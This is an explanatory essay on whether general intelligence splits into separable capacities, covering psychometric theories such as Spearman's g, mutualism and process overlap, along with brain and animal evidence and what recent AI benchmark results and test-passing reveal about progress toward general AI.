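# Whether general intelligence divides into separate capacities that can advance at different rates

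## What does it mean to say that general intelligence has parts?

General intelligence is the ability to cope with many different kinds of problem, including unfamiliar ones. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether it is one thing. Some hold that it is a single quantity, which a person or a machine has more or less of. Others hold that it is a bundle of capacities, such as memory, reasoning and visual perception, and that a mind can be far ahead in one and far behind in another. The dispute now matters outside psychology because people judge the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) by its results on particular tests. If intelligence is one quantity, a system that masters mathematics should soon be good at most other things, but if it is a bundle, the system may still be poor at them.

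GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI released in September 2026, shows why the answer is not obvious. It scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a test of advanced mathematics, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Yet it is unreliable on questions about pictures that most people answer in a minute. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions. One question shows some coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the strictest score is the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when asked each variant four times. On the groups that test vision, GPT-6 Astra scored 73.9%.

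That result is less damning than it sounds. GPT-6 Astra answered 96.8% of all the questions correctly on a single try, while the human volunteers got 90.8% of the original questions right, and no volunteer had to give 16 correct answers in a row. The researchers had also kept only questions that at least one earlier model got wrong. The order of difficulty is more telling. People did best on vision questions (84% right) and worst on mathematical and rule-following ones (76%). The order was reversed for the models, which averaged 83% on vision and 98% on the mathematical kind. Only the order is comparable, because people and models did not answer identical sets of questions. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) explains the usual name for such a profile, "jagged intelligence", which means that the boundary between what AI can and cannot do is uneven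 and does not follow the human sense of what is hard.

### Tasks, scores and capacities

To judge whether jaggedness shows that intelligence has parts, we need to distinguish tasks, scores and capacities. A task is a piece of work, such as counting mugs. A score is the number that a rule assigns to attempts at tasks. A capacity is an underlying ability, such as long-term memory or visual perception, that nobody observes directly. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, compare it to energy in physics because researchers infer it from a pattern of observations. They define intelligence as the maximal capacity to achieve a goal that is new to the person or system, and they class success on practised problems as achievement or expertise.

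A system's score can change when its capacity does not. The same GPT-6 Astra answers to Kelly and colleagues' questions score 96.8% under the single-try rule and 83.4% under the 16-answer rule. Test conditions matter as much as the scoring rule. The AGI Society lists two results for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) in which the system must work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments. The model scored 62.7% with the standard software around it and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next.

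A failure also doesn't prove that a capacity is missing. If a model could not count objects, it would tend to fail every variant of a counting question. Kelly and colleagues checked for this pattern and found little of it. Among the 12 best models, most groups of four variants that had any errors had them on only one variant. That looks more like a capacity the model uses unreliably than one it lacks. Still, errors of visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers, so vision does differ from the other capacities in some way.

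### Narrow and general AI

An AI system is narrow if it handles one kind of task and general if it handles many, regardless of how well it performs them. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, gives the example of a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and contrasts it with the first large language models (systems trained to predict the next word of a text), which were general but barely articulate. A framework that Morris and colleagues published in 2023 also separates breadth from performance, but it has only two levels of breadth, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected in 2025 that generality comes in degrees, and they proposed five levels, the highest being a system that can do every cognitive task humans can. Their scale suits a jagged system, one that is strong at some tasks and weak at others, better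 than a yes-or-no label does.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. The rival definitions differ over how much unevenness they allow:

- OpenAI's charter, which Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, quote in order to attack the whole notion as vague, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could misread pictures of mugs for ever and still qualify, provided most paid work did not depend on it.
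- Demis Hassabis, a founder of the laboratory Google DeepMind, asks for the full range of human cognition, original thought included. By the account of 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, a Chinese report of an interview with him, Hassabis regards the race for higher scores on fixed tests as optimisation for narrow tasks. On his definition a single missing capacity is enough to disqualify a system.
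- Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google holds that AGI arrived with the first large language models, because they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. He counts breadth alone, and how well the system performs is a separate matter.

GPT-6 Astra can be AGI for Agüera y Arcas and fall short for Hassabis even if they agree on every test result. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that more evidence about what systems can do will not settle such disputes, because the parties disagree about what "AGI" should mean. The AGI Society noted that neither Jensen Huang of the chipmaker NVIDIA nor Greg Brockman of OpenAI defined AGI when they said in September 2026 that it had arrived. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) raises a more basic objection by denying that human intelligence is general. If so, matching human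 intelligence would not show that a machine is general. This is a serious objection to the word "general", but it leaves open whether human or machine abilities come in separate parts.

### Three senses of "separable"

Two capacities are separable when one can be present, absent or improved without a matching change in the other. People who say that general intelligence has separable parts may mean any of three things, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

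The statistical claim is about differences between individuals, whether people or AI models. It holds that those who score well on one capacity need not score well on another. Researchers check this by testing many individuals and seeing whether scores on different capacities rise and fall together.

The mechanical claim is that different mechanisms within a single mind do different work. The classic evidence is a dissociation, a case in which one capacity is impaired while another is intact. Musser gives the example of people who lose language through brain damage but can still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas says that language models have no such clean division between language and reasoning, so the mechanical claim could be true only of people.

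The developmental claim is that capacities improve at different rates over time, for example in a child or across successive versions of an AI model.

Cars show how the three differ. The engine and the brakes are separate parts, and a mechanic can ruin either without touching the other. Yet across the cars on sale, better engines tend to go with better brakes, because makers of expensive cars spend more on every part. A buyer who looked only at performance figures would find a single dimension running from bad cars to good ones, but would be wrong to conclude that a single component makes a car good. It would also be wrong to infer from a lack of correlation that two parts share nothing. Headlights and radio run off the same battery, but if every car has a sound battery, the brightness of the lights will not correlate with the loudness of the radio. Shared machinery produces correlations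 only if it varies from one individual to the next.

A correlation between parts at any one time doesn't show whether they improve at the same rate. A car manufacturer might spend ten years improving its engines and leave the brakes unchanged. In each of those years, the more expensive cars could still have both better engines and better brakes, so the correlation would remain even as the parts advanced at very different rates. If the manufacturer instead funded work on both equally, engines and brakes would improve together despite being separate parts.

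All three patterns appear in Kelly and colleagues' results, so the same set of scores can support both sides of the argument. Their questions fall into four broad categories, and the best model overall, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first or joint first in every one. That counts against separability in the statistical sense. But when the researchers reduced the amount of reasoning another model, Gemini 4 Carbon, did before answering, its mathematical score fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, while its vision score fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. This is only a hint that the two abilities rely on different mechanisms, since the mathematical questions may simply take more steps.

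The scores also changed unevenly over time. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the vision score rose from 73.9% to 90.2%, while the score for reasoning and language stayed at 88.9%. However, the reasoning and language score is based on only 18 groups of questions and has a margin of error from 72% to 100%, so the test could easily have missed a real improvement.

### Correlation, components and factors

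Arguments about the statistical claim rely on a few tools, the most basic of which is correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores move together. Each score is first expressed as a distance above or below its test's average, in units of the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance of scores from their average). The correlation is the average, across individuals, of the product of their two results. If those who do well on one test also do well on the other, the products are mostly positive. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of scores rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means that neither helps to predict the other with a straight line. At 0.5, somebody who is one standard deviation above average on the first test will, on average, be half a standard deviation above on the second.

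Across Kelly and colleagues' 18 models, the mathematical scores and the vision scores correlate at about 0.87. When every pair of tests in a set correlates positively, psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold.

With many tests, there are too many pairs to take in, but principal component analysis can compress them. It finds the weighted sum of the tests that has the largest variance (the square of the standard deviation) across individuals. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights alone could increase the variance. The resulting weighted sum is the first principal component, and its variance is the first eigenvalue. The next component captures as much of the remaining variance as possible while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

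Take three tests, each of which correlates 0.5 with the other two. On the standard scale each test has a variance of 1, so there is a total of 3 to account for. By symmetry the first component weights the tests equally, at 1/√3 each. Its variance is one third of the sum of all the variances and correlations, with each of the three pairs counted twice:

(1/3) × (1 + 1 + 1 + 6 × 0.5) = 2

The first eigenvalue is therefore 2, so the first component explains 2/3, or 67%, of the variance. The other two components each have an eigenvalue of 0.5 and explain 17%.

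As evidence for a single underlying ability, the figure of 67% has to be judged against 33%, the share the first component would have if the three tests were completely uncorrelated. Each of the three eigenvalues would then be 1. The share also depends on the number of tests. With ten tests that all correlate 0.5, the first eigenvalue is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the share drops to 55%, even though the tests are as closely related as before.

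Factor analysis models each score as an unobserved factor that all the tests share, multiplied by a number called the test's loading, plus a remainder specific to that test. Under this model, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. In the example, each loading must be √0.5, or about 0.71, and the shared factor accounts for 50% of the variance instead of 67%. The principal component accounts for more because it also includes some of the variance specific to each test. Charles Spearman found a shared dimension of this kind in school marks in 1904 and named it the general factor, or *g*.

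We can't infer a cause from either percentage. Suppose a mind contains three unrelated processes, A, B and C, which vary equally from person to person. The first test draws on A and B, the second on B and C, and the third on A and C. Any two tests then share one process, half of what each draws on, so they correlate 0.5. The eigenvalue is again 2 and the share again 67%, yet no process contributes to all three tests. A single general ability would produce the same correlations, and so would a common outside influence, like the budget of a car. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to damage or train one process and observe what happens to the others.

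The number is useful for prediction. Someone who knows an individual's result on one of the three tests can better guess the other two, and a single summary score would preserve two thirds of the differences among the individuals tested. But this holds only for the group tested. If we keep just the nine best of Kelly and colleagues' 18 models, the correlation between mathematics and vision falls from 0.87 to about 0.73, because when models are closer in strength, the stronger ones are less likely to beat the weaker ones at everything.

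This dependence on the group matters for at least one definition of AGI. Gignac and Szodorai describe AGI as a reflection of the shared variance in artificial systems' performance, by analogy with *g* in people. Shared variance is a property of a group of systems, so no one could calculate it from GPT-6 Astra's results alone, however many tests they ran.

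## Is human intelligence one ability or many?

Hundreds of studies have found that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and they still disagree about what causes it.

### From one factor to a hierarchy

Spearman collected his first data in two English schools. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), Spearman compared how well pupils did in class with how finely they could tell apart tones, shades and weights. His best results came from a preparatory school that trained boys for Harrow, where every correlation was positive:

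| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Telling pitches apart | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

The correlations fall almost without exception down each column and along each row. A single shared factor would produce this order. Each correlation would then be the product of the two subjects' loadings on that factor, so a subject with a low loading would correlate weakly with every other subject.

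Spearman later worked out a stricter check, which splits four subjects into two pairs and multiplies the correlation within one pair by the correlation within the other. If the subjects share only one factor, all three ways of splitting them must give the same product, because each product contains the same four loadings. For the four school subjects, the products are 0.83 × 0.64 = 0.53, 0.78 × 0.67 = 0.52 and 0.70 × 0.67 = 0.47, which are close but not equal.

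In Spearman's two-factor theory, every test score reflects a general factor and a factor specific to that test. After correcting for measurement error, he put the general factor's share at 99% for classics, 74% for mathematics, 49% for music and 19% for judging weights. These figures are less precise than they look. His main result for pitch rests on 22 boys, and in one village school his correction produced a correlation of 1.01, above the maximum possible value of 1.

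Spearman's own data also contained a hint that two kinds of factor were too few. The common element in two Latin exercises overlapped only 74% with the common element in two French exercises, so each language had something of its own that was wider than a single test. Spearman was also careful about the cause of the correlations, attributing them to "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". The words in brackets are compatible with most of the rival theories that followed.

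In 1938, the American psychologist Louis Thurstone replaced the general factor with a handful of "primary mental abilities", such as verbal comprehension, number, spatial thinking and memory, which he treated as uncorrelated. Further testing showed that these abilities correlate with one another, so a general factor reappeared one level above them (Kovacs and Conway, 2016, *Process Overlap Theory*).

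Most psychologists now use a hierarchy that keeps something from both men. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) model takes its name from Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll and has three levels. Narrow abilities, such as the size of a person's vocabulary, are at the bottom. The general factor is at the top. Between them are the broad abilities, of which the main ones are:

- fluid reasoning, which is solving new problems without relying on earlier knowledge;
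- crystallised ability, which is the use of acquired knowledge and skills;
- visual-spatial processing;
- auditory processing;
- short-term or working memory;
- storage in and retrieval from long-term memory;
- processing speed.

Some researchers now use this list to score AI models. Researchers disagree about whether a general factor belongs at the top of the hierarchy. Cattell and Horn's original model had no general factor, while Carroll's did. Better data on test scores cannot easily settle the disagreement, because the hierarchy is a restricted version of a model with correlated broad abilities and no general factor. That model can therefore fit any scores that the hierarchy fits.

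In large samples that take a diverse set of tests, *g* usually accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance. The rest comes from broad abilities, narrow abilities and measurement error. Suppose *g* accounts for 45% of the variance on a particular test. Among people with exactly the same *g*, the standard deviation of scores would still be √0.55, or 0.74, of the original, which is 11 points instead of 15 on the IQ scale. Knowing a person's *g* therefore helps predict their score on any one test, but their profile across tests can still be very uneven.

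Kovacs and Conway cite many studies in which *g* explains more of the variance in test scores among people of lower ability than among people of higher ability. This is hard to reconcile with the view that *g* is a fixed property of the human mind.

### How a general factor can arise without a general ability

The example of processes A, B and C showed that unrelated causes can produce a general factor. Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, worked out a version with many causes in 1916. Suppose the mind contains N elements that vary independently and equally from person to person, and a test score is the sum of the elements that the test draws on. One test draws on a random fraction p of them and another on a random fraction q. On average they share pqN elements. Only the shared elements make the two scores move together, so the covariance (the correlation before adjusting for the spread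 of each score) is pqN. The variances of the scores are pN and qN. The correlation is therefore

pqN / √(pN × qN) = √(pq)

With 1,000 elements, p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, the tests draw on 600 and 500 elements and share about 300. The correlation is 300 / √(600 × 500), or 0.55.

Since √(pq) equals √p × √q, each correlation is a product of two loadings, as in Spearman's theory. The model therefore passes the four-subject check perfectly, although it contains no general ability. In this model, a person's *g* is the sum of all their elements, much as a country's wealth is the sum of millions of unrelated bank accounts. Kovacs and Conway cite a mathematical proof that statistics alone cannot distinguish the two theories.

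*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) lists three objections to Thomson's model from Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, both defenders of *g*. First, some very narrow tests have high loadings on *g*, though a narrow test should draw on few elements. Second, repeating digits forwards and backwards look like nearly the same task, yet scores on the two correlate only modestly. Third, brain damage can cause very specific impairments, whereas losing elements that many tests use should weaken performance across the board. All three objections are to random sampling, and they have much less force if the elements come in organised groups, because an injury could then destroy one group and spare the rest.

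#### Mutualism

Van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different explanation, mutualism, in which capacities begin unrelated and help one another to grow. A child with a good short-term memory picks up better strategies for thinking, for instance, and better strategies make short-term memory more efficient. They borrowed the mathematics from models of species that benefit each other:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

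Here xᵢ is the level of capacity i, aᵢ its speed of growth and Kᵢ the limit it would reach on its own, which might depend on the size of some part of the brain. The first term describes growth that slows as the capacity nears its limit. The second term adds the help from every other capacity j, and Mᵢⱼ is the strength of that help. Growth stops when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

so each adult capacity equals its own limit plus a contribution from all the others.

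If there are only two capacities and each helps the other with strength 0.2, their adult levels are x₁ = (K₁ + 0.2K₂)/0.96 and x₂ = (K₂ + 0.2K₁)/0.96, so each depends on both limits. If the limits are independent and equally variable, the adult capacities correlate at 2 × 0.2 / (1 + 0.2²), or 0.38, even though they were unconnected at birth.

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 capacities each. When the capacities had independent limits and did not strengthen one another, they were uncorrelated. When the limits correlated at 0.5, as a theory with a single underlying cause would suggest, a general factor appeared. Independent limits gave nearly the same result when the capacities strengthened one another at a rate of only 0.05, which produced correlations of about 0.5. These small effects add up because each capacity is strengthened by 15 others, so one that would reach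 3 on its own ends at about 12. When the effects were stronger within four groups of capacities than between them, the simulation produced four broad factors with a general factor above them, much like the CHC hierarchy.

In this model, two people can have the same *g* for different reasons. One might have an exceptionally high limit for memory and the other for language, and in each case the advantage spreads to other abilities.

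Test results in the first three years of life hardly predict results at 18, but tests taken later in childhood predict them better. The mutualism model implies this pattern, because the capacities need time to affect one another.

More direct support comes from studies that follow people over time. Kievit and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, studied 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who reasoned better gained more vocabulary. A model in which the two abilities help each other grow fitted these changes better than one with a single general factor, and better than one in which reasoning improves knowledge but not the reverse. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic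 Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same pattern in 227 children aged six to eight over three rounds of testing.

Because these studies observed growth without intervening in it, they cannot rule out a shared cause, such as a home full of books, that speeds up both vocabulary and reasoning. Some versions of mutualism also imply exactly the same correlations as a one-factor model, so researchers cannot use adult test scores to distinguish the two. A stronger test would be to train one capacity and measure whether the other improves.

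#### Process overlap

Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory resembles Thomson's but is more structured. In their account, each test question requires both specific processes, such as verbal or spatial ones, and executive processes, which keep a goal in mind, suppress distractions and switch between rules. Verbal questions rarely need spatial processes, but questions of almost every kind need some executive ones. The tests correlate because of this overlap, even though no single process is used in all of them.

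The theory also specifies how the processes combine. Within one domain they add up, so a strong verbal process can make up for a weak one. Across domains the chances multiply, so verbal skill cannot make up for an executive failure:

chance of a correct answer = chance of passing the executive part × chance of passing the specific part

Suppose two people have a 60% and a 90% chance of passing the verbal part of a question. If each has a 95% chance of passing the executive part, they answer 57% and 86% of questions correctly, a gap of 29 points. If each has a 30% chance, they answer 18% and 27% correctly, a gap of 9 points, so the executive bottleneck hides most of the difference in verbal skill. This would explain why *g* accounts for more of the variance in groups of lower ability, where more of the errors come from the same few executive processes.

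Studies of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, support the theory. In a typical working-memory task, people read sentences aloud while remembering the last word of each. Such tasks correlate with IQ as high as 0.80, compared with less than 0.30 for simple mental tasks. Two meta-analyses found correlations of 0.72 and 0.85 between working memory and fluid reasoning.

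John Duncan's experiments on "goal neglect" illustrate executive failure. He asked people to read letters from one of two streams on a screen and to switch streams when a sign appeared. Some ignored the sign, although they could repeat the instruction correctly afterwards. Almost everyone more than one standard deviation below average in fluid reasoning made this error, but few people above average did.

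An experiment in *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (2023) gives causal evidence that reasoning depends on executive processes. Scores on difficult reasoning puzzles fell when the experimenters put an extra load on people's executive processes, but not when they loaded verbal or visual storage. The paper also identifies two weaknesses in the theory. Kovacs and Conway never list exactly which executive processes they mean, which makes the theory hard to refute. And tasks that require people to track relations between items predict fluid reasoning much better than executive control tasks do.

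The theory may also explain less of *g* than it first appears to. A third meta-analysis that Kovacs and Conway cite found a correlation of only 0.48 between working memory and *g* itself, which means the two share about a quarter of their variance. Kovacs and Conway accept that overlap is probably not the only source of the general factor.

Defenders of *g* can argue that it reflects a property affecting every mental process, rather than a single ability that people use for everything. Jensen, who denied that *g* was a mental process at all, suggested that this property might be something like the speed of mental operations. The idea is reasonable, but each biological candidate explains little so far. The condition of the brain's white matter, the fibres that connect distant regions, accounts for about 10% of the variance in *g*. *Human Intelligence*, a commentary in the journal *eLife*,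 reports that the features of individual neurons also explain only a minority of the differences between people. Deary, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Those Evenings of the Brain*, still treat a molecular biology of intelligence as a goal.

### Where human capacities come apart

Brain injuries show which capacities can fail alone. Damage in one place can impair spatial abilities and spare verbal ones, while damage elsewhere does the reverse. This two-way pattern rules out the possibility that patients fail spatial tests first simply because those tests are harder. Frontal damage can also impair fluid reasoning but spare crystallised ability, so that patients keep their knowledge but struggle with new problems. Zaidel (2016), in *Overall intelligence and localized brain damage*, warns that such patients' average scores on an intelligence test can mislead, because only the separate subtests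 reveal which function the damage has affected.

Kovacs and Conway think this evidence refutes a general ability inside each person. They argue that if somebody used one ability for both vocabulary and mental rotation, an injury could not impair only one of them. This argument works against a theory in which *g* alone determines performance, but not against Spearman's, in which each test also requires a specific ability. Losing that specific ability would lower performance on one test and spare the others. Injuries prove that the mind has separable parts, but those parts may still have something in common.

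Two larger lesion studies, with 241 and 182 patients, link *g* to regions spread across the brain, especially the front of the brain and the fibres that connect it to other areas. So some kinds of brain damage lower performance on many kinds of task.

Capacities can also develop unevenly from the start. In 1994 Paul Wang and Ursula Bellugi compared young people with two genetic conditions, Williams syndrome and Down syndrome. The Williams syndrome group was better at remembering spoken digits, while the Down syndrome group was better at remembering positions in space. A difference in general ability alone could not explain why each group did better on one of the tests.

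The clearest human example of capacities advancing at different rates is the Flynn effect, the rise in average intelligence test scores through the twentieth century. Kovacs and Conway report gains of up to 15 IQ points per generation on tests of fluid reasoning, but only two or three points over half a century on vocabulary and mental arithmetic. Yet at any one time, people who were good at reasoning still tended to have larger vocabularies.

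### The dispute over brain scans

Brain scans might show whether different capacities use different brain networks in healthy people. Adam Hampshire and colleagues tested this in *Fractionating Human Intelligence* (2012). More than 44,000 people took 12 mental tests online, and 16 others took the same tests in a brain scanner. The scans showed two networks, one more active in tests of short-term memory and the other in tests of reasoning. How strongly each test activated each network also matched how the online scores grouped together. The university said in a press release that the research "debunks the IQ myth".

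Haier, Karama and colleagues (2014), in *A comment on "Fractionating Intelligence" and the peer review process*, objected that the independence of the networks came from the method. Factor analysis can describe the same data using different sets of factors. The original analysis of the scans contained a strong general factor, which Hampshire's team then "rotated" into factors that the mathematics forced to be independent. The critics added that the group of 16 was small and that three of its members did not fit the two-network pattern.

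Hampshire and Owen (2014), in *RE: Comment about 'Fractionating Human Intelligence'*, gave a good answer to the objection about factor rotation. They compared the activity of brain regions across the 12 tests without using factor analysis. Regions within the same network rose and fell together, with correlations of around 0.9 in several cases. Only three correlations between regions in different networks were significant, and many were close to zero. They attributed those three to noise, such as head movements.

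That supports separability in the mechanical sense, but it doesn't rule out *g*. The analysis compared tests, using brain activity averaged over 16 people, so it could not show whether people with an efficient memory network also tend to have an efficient reasoning network. Hampshire and Owen accept that the capacities of separate networks could be highly correlated, and they consider scans too unreliable to measure such differences between people.

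A review in Discover, *How Intelligent is IQ?*, adds that if every test needs both abilities, their sum would still behave like *g*. Similarly, basketball requires height and agility, and one could measure a person's aptitude for it without believing that the two are the same thing.

### General factors in other animals

Correlations between people's test scores might come from schooling or familiarity with tests, but mice have neither. In 2003 Louis Matzel and colleagues gave 56 mice five learning tasks, including finding their way through water and avoiding an unpleasant stimulus. The first principal component explained 38% of the variance. Five unrelated tasks would give 20%, so there is a weak general factor. If all the tasks correlated equally, 38% would mean a correlation of about 0.23 between each pair. Some of that correlation could reflect temperament, since a nervous mouse may do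 badly at everything.

Researchers have also found general factors in chimpanzees, and chimpanzees with a thicker cortex tend to score higher. However, the evidence that different cognitive abilities correlate positively is weaker in animals than in people. Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues combined 555 correlations from many species in 2020 and found an average correlation of only 0.19. The animal evidence makes it unlikely that human culture is the sole cause of *g*, but it also shows that brains can learn many kinds of things even when the abilities involved don't correlate strongly.

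### Gardner's multiple intelligences

The best-known case for many intelligences comes from Howard Gardner, an American psychologist. In *Frames of Mind* (1983) he proposed seven: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily, interpersonal (understanding others) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). He later added an eighth, for recognising patterns in nature. He based the list on evidence from brain injuries, prodigies and people with one outstanding talent and severe difficulties elsewhere, rather than on test scores.

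Psychologists who work with test scores reply that most of Howard Gardner's categories correlate. In Spearman's data on schoolboys, music already correlated with every academic subject. In 2006 Beth Visser and colleagues gave 200 adults two tests for each of Gardner's eight intelligences. The linguistic, logical, spatial, naturalistic and interpersonal tests all loaded substantially on *g*, the general factor. The bodily tests and some of the musical and intrapersonal ones loaded more weakly.

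Gardner replied that such tests require language and logic regardless of what they are meant to measure. This is a fair objection to a written test of social understanding, but it makes his theory hard to check until someone produces better tests. His evidence, such as a musical prodigy who struggles with reading, shows that one person can be strong in one ability and weak in another. The two abilities can still be positively correlated across the population. Spearman noted that the best musician in his school was far from the top in other subjects, and he saw no conflict with a correlation, since a correlation is only a tendency.

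Under mutualism, Gardner's intelligences would be fully independent only if developing one did nothing to develop the others. In simulations by van der Maas and colleagues, the general factor weakens as groups of capacities contribute less to each other's growth. The correlations in real scores suggest that neither biology nor upbringing makes people's abilities fully independent, at least the academic ones.

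### What carries over to machines

If all the correlations in a set of test scores are positive, a general factor follows mathematically, whether the scores belong to people, mice or AI models. Human capacities develop together over a long childhood, depend on the same blood supply and nerve fibres, and rely on executive processes with narrow limits. AI models have none of these features, although training data and computing power might link their abilities in other ways. A general factor in their scores would therefore need its own explanation, and we cannot infer from human data how closely a machine's abilities must be correlated.

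Human research can also mislead about which capacities to look for, because correlations between people's test scores don't reveal a capacity that everyone shares. Kovacs and Conway give the example of a reasoning puzzle with coloured shapes, which requires colour vision even though colour vision explains none of the differences in scores among people who see colours normally. The CHC list describes how people differ, so it may also omit abilities that nearly all of them have. Few tests for adults check whether someone can remember meeting the examiner that morning, because almost everyone can. A machine could do well on every broad ability that varies between people and still lack one that psychologists never thought to measure.

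## Does passing a test show progress toward general intelligence?

A machine can excel at chess without having general intelligence. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, but it could only play chess. Chilson and Schwitzgebel remark in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) that even the cleverest chess program could not find its way to city hall. People once thought chess was a good test of general intelligence because a person who plays well has to plan, remember and reason, and it seemed that a machine able to beat the best players would have to do the same.

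The correlations that let psychologists predict one human ability from another did not apply to Deep Blue. Its programmers had built only the ability to play chess, so its results were no guide to how well it would read or see.

### The first-step fallacy

Admirers nevertheless called Deep Blue the first step of an AI revolution. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) collects similar claims. IBM described Watson, its question-answering system, as a first step into a new era of computing, and others called GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, a step toward general intelligence.

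The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this way of thinking the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. This is the belief that researchers have been moving along a single path towards AI since their first programs, so that even a trivial improvement counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The monkey does get slightly closer to the moon, but climbing can't take it past the top of the tree.

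Mitchell's history of AI includes several examples of early progress that did not lead to general intelligence. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In the 1980s companies built "expert systems" from rules that human specialists had written down. These programs did well on familiar cases but failed on unfamiliar ones, because the specialists also relied on common sense they had never thought to write down. Funding collapsed twice after the field failed to deliver on its promises.

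Mitchell listed GPT-3 among the doubtful first steps, but its successors kept the basic approach, added the ability to reason at length before answering, and became far more general. In July 2026, OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* that one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, and had beaten the video game Pokémon FireRed. So Dreyfus identified a bad inference, but he did not show that early successes lead nowhere. The enthusiasts of 2020 reasoned from one impressive result just as those of 1997 had, but the method behind the 2020 result happened to be one that could go much further.

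### Skill and the ability to learn new skills

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet made the argument more precise. How well a system performs a task depends on what it knew beforehand and how much it has practised, as well as on its intelligence. Developers can therefore use training data to "buy" skill, as ARC Prize, a foundation Chollet set up with Mike Knoop, puts it. The system's performance then doesn't show how well it copes with anything new.

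Suppose two people reach the same standard at chess, one after 100 games and the other after 100,000. Their skill is equal, but the first needed a thousandth of the practice. Chollet defines intelligence as this efficiency at learning, measured on tasks for which nobody prepared the system. A fair comparison has to allow for what each learner knew at the start, how much experience it then had, and how far the new tasks differ from the old. Gignac and Szodorai draw a similar distinction between intelligence and achievement, but under Chollet's definition intelligence also depends on how much experience learning takes, so two systems that both solve a new problem can differ in intelligence if one needed far more attempts.

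*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a short dialogue in reply to Chollet, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is the whole of it. The doubt is reasonable, since a doctor with thirty years of experience may learn new things more slowly than a student, and most patients would still consult the doctor. ARC Prize says that automating most economically valuable work would be a useful goal but the wrong measure of intelligence. Someone who cares mainly about that goal has less reason to mind how a system acquired its skills. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the practical worry that a test built on Chollet's definition may only measure aptitude for one class of puzzle.

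### How much a pass should change one's mind

Suppose 1,000 AI systems take a test, 100 of them are general by some agreed definition, and 90 of those 100 pass. How strongly a pass indicates that a system is general then depends on how many of the other 900 also pass.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI systems are general, and 90 of those 100 pass a test. If only 5% of the other 900 pass, that adds 45 systems, and the chance that a system that passed is general is 90/135, or 67%. But if developers train their systems for the test and 80% of the other 900 now pass, that adds 720 systems, and the chance falls to 90/810, or 11%, barely above the 10% chance before the test. Passing is then almost no evidence that a system is general, even though the general systems perform as they did before.

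The same calculation in terms of odds is

odds after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of general systems / pass rate of the others)

The odds start at 1 to 9. In the first case, the ratio in brackets is 0.9/0.05 = 18, which raises the odds to 2 to 1. In the second case, it is 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, which raises them only to 1 to 8. Nobody knows the true pass rates, but people who disagree about a result often disagree about the pass rate in the denominator without saying so.

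More tests help if they are different enough. Passing a second, unrelated test with the same 5% rate would raise the probability from 67% to 97%. If the training that helps a system pass the first test also gets it through the second, the extra pass adds little evidence.

A test therefore remains informative as long as systems that aren't general have trouble passing it. The tasks should be new, so that nobody can have memorised the answers. Developers should not know the format in advance, or they can produce thousands of practice examples. The tasks should also be varied enough that no single trick works on all of them. Publishing the test undermines the first two conditions. Once companies compete on a benchmark, the pass rate of systems that aren't general rises from roughly 5% towards roughly 80%, and a score that was impressive one year may mean little a few years later.

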